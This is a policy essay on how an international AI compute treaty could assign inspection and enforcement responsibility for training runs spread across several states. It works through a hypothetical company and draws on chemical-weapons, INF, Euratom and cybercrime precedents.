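Governments would be the hardest tenants to place. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover it. Moving that work into a shared AI building would bring inspectors closer to it. An agency would probably prefer its own building. That would protect the other tenants but leave inspectors with a site where almost everything was secret.

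## Training runs that cross borders and the state that is inspected

However many tenants share a cloud region, its buildings usually stand in one country, so one government can order access to all of them. Suppose the invented company, by contrast, is spread across three states. It is based in the first, the home state, where sites A, B and C stand. Site D is in the second, which we can call D's state. The company keeps a backup of its latest checkpoint on rented disks in the third, the storage state.

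For 105 days, the company trains one model on A, B and D while C serves customers. A and B together supply 21 million chip-days and D supplies 5.25 million. The total of 26.25 million exceeds the 25 million limit, but neither state's share does. A foreign government that suspects the run has to know where to send its inspection request and who must let the inspectors in. If the inspectors find the run, the government also has to know which state broke the treaty.

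### Runs that have already crossed borders

Developers had trained a model across borders before the academic run on supercomputers in Finland, the United States and the Netherlands. Shah and Blier cite INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained across three continents in 2024. They also point out that some valuable training data can't legally leave a given location. A law that keeps data in one country can therefore lead a developer to spread a training run across borders, because the developer can train part of the model where the data is and send only the updates abroad.

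The Agora run over the ordinary internet shows how hard it can be to say who a training run belongs to. According to Avraham and colleagues, nobody ever held the full model, and no single entity owned or directed the machines. But Pluralis Research ran the Authorizer, a program that admitted each machine and assigned it a part of the model. Pluralis also hosted the services that saved checkpoints and monitored progress. Inspectors looking for someone to answer for such a run would start with the operator of these services. The training method doesn't need them, though, so a group with something to hide might manage without them.

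Chinese companies have trained models abroad because American export controls limit the chips they can get at home. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, to train a model on rented servers with NVIDIA chips. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken its laws. That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers. These are press accounts, and no inspectorate has confirmed them. If the Journal's account is right, a network tap could not have detected the data entering Malaysia, because the engineers carried it in on hard drives.

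American companies may soon have much larger sites abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) discusses agreements that President Trump announced in May 2025 with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build data centers for leading AI models. In August 2026, Brookings was still discussing what would happen if the plans were carried out. By then Iranian drones had damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East, so inspectors might also have to visit a site in a war zone.

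### Who is inspected under the chemical weapons rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules now in force. Its challenge inspections can take place anywhere under a member's "jurisdiction or control". The U.S. government explains that the older Biological Weapons Convention applied those words to the weapons themselves. The chemical treaty's negotiators could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent if a company it partly owns develops the agent in another member state. They avoided the question by applying the words to places instead.

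Each member is therefore responsible for everything in the places it controls, no matter who owns it. Those places include its territory, its registered ships and aircraft, its military bases abroad and any territory it occupies. Each member is also responsible for chemical weapons that the state itself owns or possesses elsewhere.

By that logic, the state where D is located is responsible for what happens there, whatever the company's nationality. The company's home state would share responsibility only if, for example, D stood on one of its military bases or its government owned the equipment there. Under a treaty that copied this wording, the building's location alone would settle the case of a partly state-owned cloud company abroad, which the chemical negotiators found difficult.

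The Chemical Weapons Convention has special rules for a facility that stands in one state but is "of another State". It calls the state where the facility stands the Host State. A commercial data center probably does not qualify, so the state where it stands would be the inspected state, and its owner's home state would have no formal role.

If D were a government laboratory of the home state, the two states would divide the work:

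| Task | Home state (inspected) | D's state (Host State) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receiving notice | At least 12 hours before arrival | At the same moment |
| Negotiating the perimeter and access | Yes | No role of its own |
| Getting the team to the site in time | Yes | Must help |
| Objecting to an inspector | In advance only | In advance only |
| Answering for a breach at D | Yes | Only for its own duties |

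Under Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification rules, any member state on the team's route must also let it through. The rules for challenge inspections exclude nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the team, but not nationals of the Host State. An AI treaty should probably exclude Host State nationals too, since D's state may have as much to hide as the home state, or may want to learn the company's secrets.

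### Who has to punish the company

OPCW's *Article VII* also requires each member to ban people and companies anywhere on its territory from activity the convention prohibits, and to apply its criminal law to its own citizens when they carry out such activity abroad. The second duty covers only "natural persons", not companies.

If the home state's engineers travelled to D and started the illegal run there, the home state would have to treat them as criminals but could leave their employer alone. D's state would have to act against both, which it might be reluctant to do if the company was its largest foreign investor.

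The rule is harder to apply if the engineers stay on the home campus and control D's chips remotely, which the chemical treaty's drafters had little reason to worry about. The home state could argue that the training happened at D, where the chips are, and D's state could argue that it happened where the engineers gave the commands. An AI treaty should specify that a training run takes place in both states, so that neither can claim it is only the other's responsibility. It should also extend each state's duty over its citizens abroad to cover companies and the subsidiaries they control.

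The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for holding two states responsible at once. When one member has abandoned chemical weapons on another's territory, the U.S. government reads the convention as giving each state a separate and full duty to destroy them, so one state's refusal does not excuse the other. The state that abandoned the weapons must supply the money and technical help, while the other only has to cooperate. If the same rule applied to the example, the home state would have to pay for and organize the deletion of an illegal model at D. D's state would have to allow the deletion, and would still be in breach if the home state did nothing.

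### American missiles on European bases

The INF Treaty had only two parties when it took effect, the United States and the Soviet Union, but some of the missiles it banned were in other countries. Soviet inspectors needed legal access to American bases in five of those countries, so the United States signed a separate agreement with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom on 11 December 1987, three days after signing the treaty.

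The US Government's *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* leaves the United States "fully responsible" to the Soviet Union for US facilities in the five host countries. The hosts promised to help, but took on no duties under the treaty beyond those they had expressly accepted. In the treaty's inspection protocol, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, each superpower only takes note of the other's assurance that its hosts have agreed.

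A host had 90 minutes to approve the inspectors' flight plan and had to help the team meet the treaty's nine-hour limit for reaching the site. The host could nominate some of the escorts and examine the inspectors' equipment together with the Americans. It could object to an inspector in advance, but only because of a crime or a past expulsion. The United States also promised not to change the treaty's inspection rules in ways that affected the hosts without their agreement.

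At least an hour before the Soviet team left the airport, the United States had to tell the host which site the team had chosen. Even an hour's warning could matter for AI, because Site D's link can send out the weights of a trillion-parameter model in 53 minutes. A single official could phone the site in time for it to do so. But D's state would have known even earlier, from the flight notice, that inspectors were coming to its territory. If the company had only one site there, that notice could be enough to guess which site they would inspect.

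This arrangement would make the home state responsible for D without leaving inspectors stuck at D's border. It worked well for missiles because the American government owned them and their launchers, could order its own soldiers to open a hangar, and was allied with all five hosts. A private company's data center in a country with its own AI ambitions would be a harder case. A cloud provider with sites in 30 countries would also need 30 such promises. It would be easier to put the hosts' duties in the main treaty, so that every government accepted them by joining.

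The basing agreement lasted 13 years and no longer gives anyone a right to inspect. Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists its end date as 1 June 2001.

The treaty also had to keep working after the Soviet Union broke up, when six of the twelve successor states had sites open to inspection. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had one each, and took no further part after those sites were gone. The other four, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine, agreed on how to divide among themselves the inspections of American sites. States that share a training run could share a quota in the same way, so that a company with sites in four countries would not give its rivals four times as many visits.

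### Enrichment plants with several owners

Several governments can also own one sensitive business together. In the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970, the Netherlands, West Germany and the United Kingdom agreed to set up joint companies to build and run gas centrifuge plants for enriching uranium. They also agreed that international safeguards would apply. The treaty took effect in July 1971, and Overheid.nl's *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany* (1970) lists no end date.

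Joint ownership could easily have produced a dispute over whose plant it was. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, as quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, applies safeguards to peaceful nuclear activities in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere". Under that wording, each of the three governments could have been said to control a plant in any of the three countries. In practice, the IAEA inspects each plant under the safeguards agreement that covers the country where it stands.

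When the partners wanted a plant in the United States, they signed a further agreement with the American government in Washington in July 1992. A later treaty, reproduced by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, refers to it as an agreement on establishing, building and operating the plant. The partners therefore settled the terms with the new host by treaty instead of leaving them to a company's lease. A government about to host a site the size of D could also be required to agree to terms by treaty before the first chips arrive.

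Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, offers a more ambitious model. Non-nuclear-weapon states may conclude safeguards agreements individually or together. The opening of the European agreement, in energia.gob.es' *Acuerdo Salvaguarda*, notes that Euratom's members have given powers to common institutions. IAEA's *INFCIRC/193* lists the original parties as seven countries, Euratom and the IAEA. Euratom also has its own inspectors, so the IAEA deals with a regional inspectorate as well as national governments.

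The European Union could try something similar for an AI gigafactory with sites in several member states. One regional body would receive the request and keep one account for the whole run, so no member could claim that the missing chip-days belonged to its neighbor. This works in Europe because the members had already given a common institution real authority. The home state and D's state may have no such institution, and a shared customer may be their only connection.

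### A checkpoint in the third state

Suppose inspectors are in building B, where a company engineer can open the backup checkpoint from a terminal. The disks that hold the checkpoint are in the storage state. The inspectors have permission to be in the room, but it is not obvious that they may look at a file held abroad.

The closest widely adopted rules come from criminal law, in the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which has been in force since 2004. The United States has joined, but China and Russia have not. Article 19 requires each member to let its police search a computer on its territory and quickly extend the search to a second computer they can lawfully reach from the first. The second computer must also be on that state's territory, so Article 19 would not cover the backup.

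Article 32 allows police to access data across a border without the other government's permission if the data is publicly available, or if it is stored in another member state and someone with lawful authority to disclose it agrees voluntarily. If an AI treaty adopted the same rule, the company could agree to show the inspectors its checkpoint. A company with an illegal run would refuse, and the inspectors would have to ask the storage state for help and wait.

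The EU courts have been more willing to let inspectors obtain data stored abroad. In April 2024, European Commission officials inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, because they suspected it had received unfair foreign subsidies. They asked for certain employees' mailboxes, which were on servers in China. Nuctech objected that handing them over could break Chinese law and asked the courts to suspend the inspection decision.

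In August 2024, the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the decision. One concern was that companies could otherwise escape inspections by storing their records outside the EU. The vice-president of the Court of Justice dismissed Nuctech's appeal in March 2025. Both orders dealt only with whether to suspend the decision while the main case went on, so they are weaker authority than a final judgment. They also applied EU law to companies doing business in the EU, so they don't give a foreign inspectorate any right to data in China.

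Still, a rule based on what staff can access from the inspected premises would suit AI much better than one based on where the data is stored, because a company can change the storage country within hours. Under an access-based rule, inspectors could examine any checkpoint that the engineers in building B normally use, wherever it is stored.

The company could cancel its engineers' passwords as soon as it received notice of an inspection. The rule should therefore cover everything that staff could open during, say, the 90 days before the notice, and require the company to restore their access. Inspectors could also ask for a hash of the checkpoint instead of the file. The company would compute the hash in the storage state, and the inspectors would compare it with the records from building B. The storage state might accept this more readily, since no personal data or trade secrets would leave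 its territory.

If the company refused, the inspectors could rely on the duties of the state where the checkpoint is stored. Under rules like those for chemical weapons, that state is responsible for what is in its territory, even if it does not know the checkpoint exists. But the requesting government would have to identify a building, and a cloud provider might have spread the checkpoint over several.

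### Three possible rules

A treaty could assign responsibility to the state where the chips are located, the state of the operator's nationality, or all the states involved. The table applies each option to the company's training run.

| | Territory of the chips | Nationality of the operator | All states involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives the request | Home state and D's state, separately | Home state | All three states at once |
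| Who must open site D | D's state | Home state, with help from D's state | D's state |
| Who answers for the backup | Nobody, because it contains no chips | Home state | Storage state and home state |
| Chip-days each state must explain | 21 million and 5.25 million | 26.25 million | 26.25 million, jointly |
| Where it breaks down | Nobody adds up the shares | The operator changes nationality | One state delays everyone |

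A **territorial** rule, under which the state where the hardware is located is inspected, is the simplest for inspectors because the government that receives the request also controls the police and the roads. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) uses this rule for chip accounting, where it works because each chip is in one country at a time. Each state would report the location and identifier of every advanced AI chip in its territory, and would keep chips suited to data centers only in a few permitted kinds of place or in time-limited transit between them.

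Reporting by state works badly for a training run that crosses a border, because both states could truthfully report totals within the limit even if the whole run exceeds it. Someone has to notice that the two figures belong to the same model. *Keep the Future Human (2023)* proposes that those responsible for AI computing report their totals to an international agency as well as to their home country, and that the hardware eventually report to the agency directly. If each report also included an identifier for the run, the agency could add the shares without relying on either government.

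D's state might object to being blamed for a foreign company's decisions. The home state might object to the escorts, because the chemical rules let officials of the inspected state accompany the team, and officials of D's state could then follow inspectors through halls full of another country's most valuable technology. Brookings warns that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence arrangements, and that hosting AI sites could give a government leverage in a dispute. A host that could speed up or slow down an inspection would have another source of leverage.

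Under a nationality rule, the home state answers for everything its companies do, so the full 26.25 million chip-days appear in one account and the company can't hide a run by splitting it between countries. The home state can also demand headquarters records that D's state might never obtain.

The difficulty is deciding who the operator is. The company could transfer D to a subsidiary registered in D's state, or to a partnership in which it owns 49%. In the reported Malaysian case, a Chinese company ran the training on rented servers, so the owner of the machines and the developer of the model could have had different nationalities. For Agora, a rule based on the nationality of each machine's owner would have made inspection absurd. The treaty would need a test based on who decides what the chips compute, with the company's registration as one piece of evidence.

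D's state would object to another government promising foreigners access to its territory. The INF hosts accepted such a promise only under a separate agreement that protected their sovereignty. Without a similar agreement, the home state could be in breach because D's state refused to let inspectors in.

**All states involved.** In a joint inspection, the inspectorate would notify all three states together, and each would open its own part of the run. This option best reflects how the run is spread across states, and it allows coordinated visits that prevent the operator from moving work between sites. But it also gives more governments a chance to leak the plan or delay the inspection. If each state had an independent 90% chance of granting access on time, all three would do so 73% of the time, and all the states in a ten-state run would do so 35% of the time.

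Each state should therefore have to open its own sites to inspectors even if the others refuse, as with abandoned chemical weapons. States would probably object to being held responsible for a run when they could not see the parts of it in other countries. They might accept full responsibility for giving inspectors access to sites on their own territory, and partial responsibility for the run itself if they had known about it or ignored an obvious warning.

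*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an illustrative text for banning superintelligence, combines two of these rules. The nation where a suspected site is located must grant access within 24 hours of the call for an inspection. Each member must also stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from exceeding the training limits, and a company's home state arguably has jurisdiction over what its headquarters orders abroad, though this is not explicit in the draft. The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each member's territory, so one inspection of the company's network could count against two or three members' quotas.

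A similar combination seems most practical for the example. D's state would open D to inspectors, because nobody else can. The home state would make the company declare the whole run under one identifier, including the parts abroad, and would answer for a false declaration. The inspectorate would notify the states together whenever a declared or suspected run involved more than one of them. No single state would answer for everything, but each would have a duty it could carry out.

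### When one of the states has not joined

If D's state stays outside the treaty, the territory rule no longer covers D. Inspectors would confirm the home state's 21 million chip-days, find them lawful and end the inspection there. Under the nationality rule, the home state must still answer for 26.25 million chip-days, but inspectors could check only four-fifths of them on the ground. D's state would be absent from any joint inspection.

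The chemical rules deal with part of this problem. If a member's own facility stands in a non-member state, paragraph 20 of Part II requires the member to take "all necessary measures" to get inspectors in and, if it fails, to show that it took them. A private company's data center probably wouldn't count as the member's own facility, so a treaty that copied the paragraph unchanged would leave nobody with a duty to open D to inspectors.

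Paragraph 21 covers the reverse case, in which a non-member controls a place on a member's territory. A foreign government's data center would be an example. The member must again do everything necessary to provide access, or show that it tried. An ordinary foreign tenant is a simpler case, because the building it rents remains under local law. If a company from a non-member state trained a model at campus C, the territory rule would still require the member state where C is located to let inspectors in, whereas a rule based only on nationality would not.

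For a private site in a non-member state, the treaty could put the burden of proof on the company. If a chip registry showed that the company had shipped 50,000 chips to D, those chips could have supplied at most 5.25 million chip-days over 105 days. The treaty could count all 5.25 million toward the company's largest run unless the company proved otherwise. The company would then have to limit that run to 19.75 million chip-days at home or persuade D's state to admit inspectors. This rule would miss chips that the company rented from someone else in D's state, because the registry would list them under another owner.

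Inspectors could also tap the network at campus C, the home end of the connection, and record what went to D and what came back without the consent of D's state. The company could avoid the tap by flying disks between the sites, but with one exchange a day, the copies would have to train for 8,640 ten-second steps between synchronizations, far longer than in the published tests of low-communication training. Disks would be more useful for moving a finished model or a large dataset.

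The remaining option is to keep chips out of non-member states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer, whether domestic or international. The *Tentative Draft* adds a presumption against selling AI chips to non-members, and *Keep the Future Human* would pair export limits with technical support for states that join. These measures would affect only future deliveries. A state that already had 50,000 chips could keep using them for years, and a government with its own chip industry would be less affected.

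The *Tentative Draft* goes much further if a state, member or not, pursues superintelligence in violation of the draft's rules. It would permit sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military action against AI hardware. Many governments would refuse to sign a treaty that authorized attacks on states that had never accepted it. A host like D's state would have its own reason to hesitate, because a foreign company's decision about what to run on chips there could make the host's territory a target.
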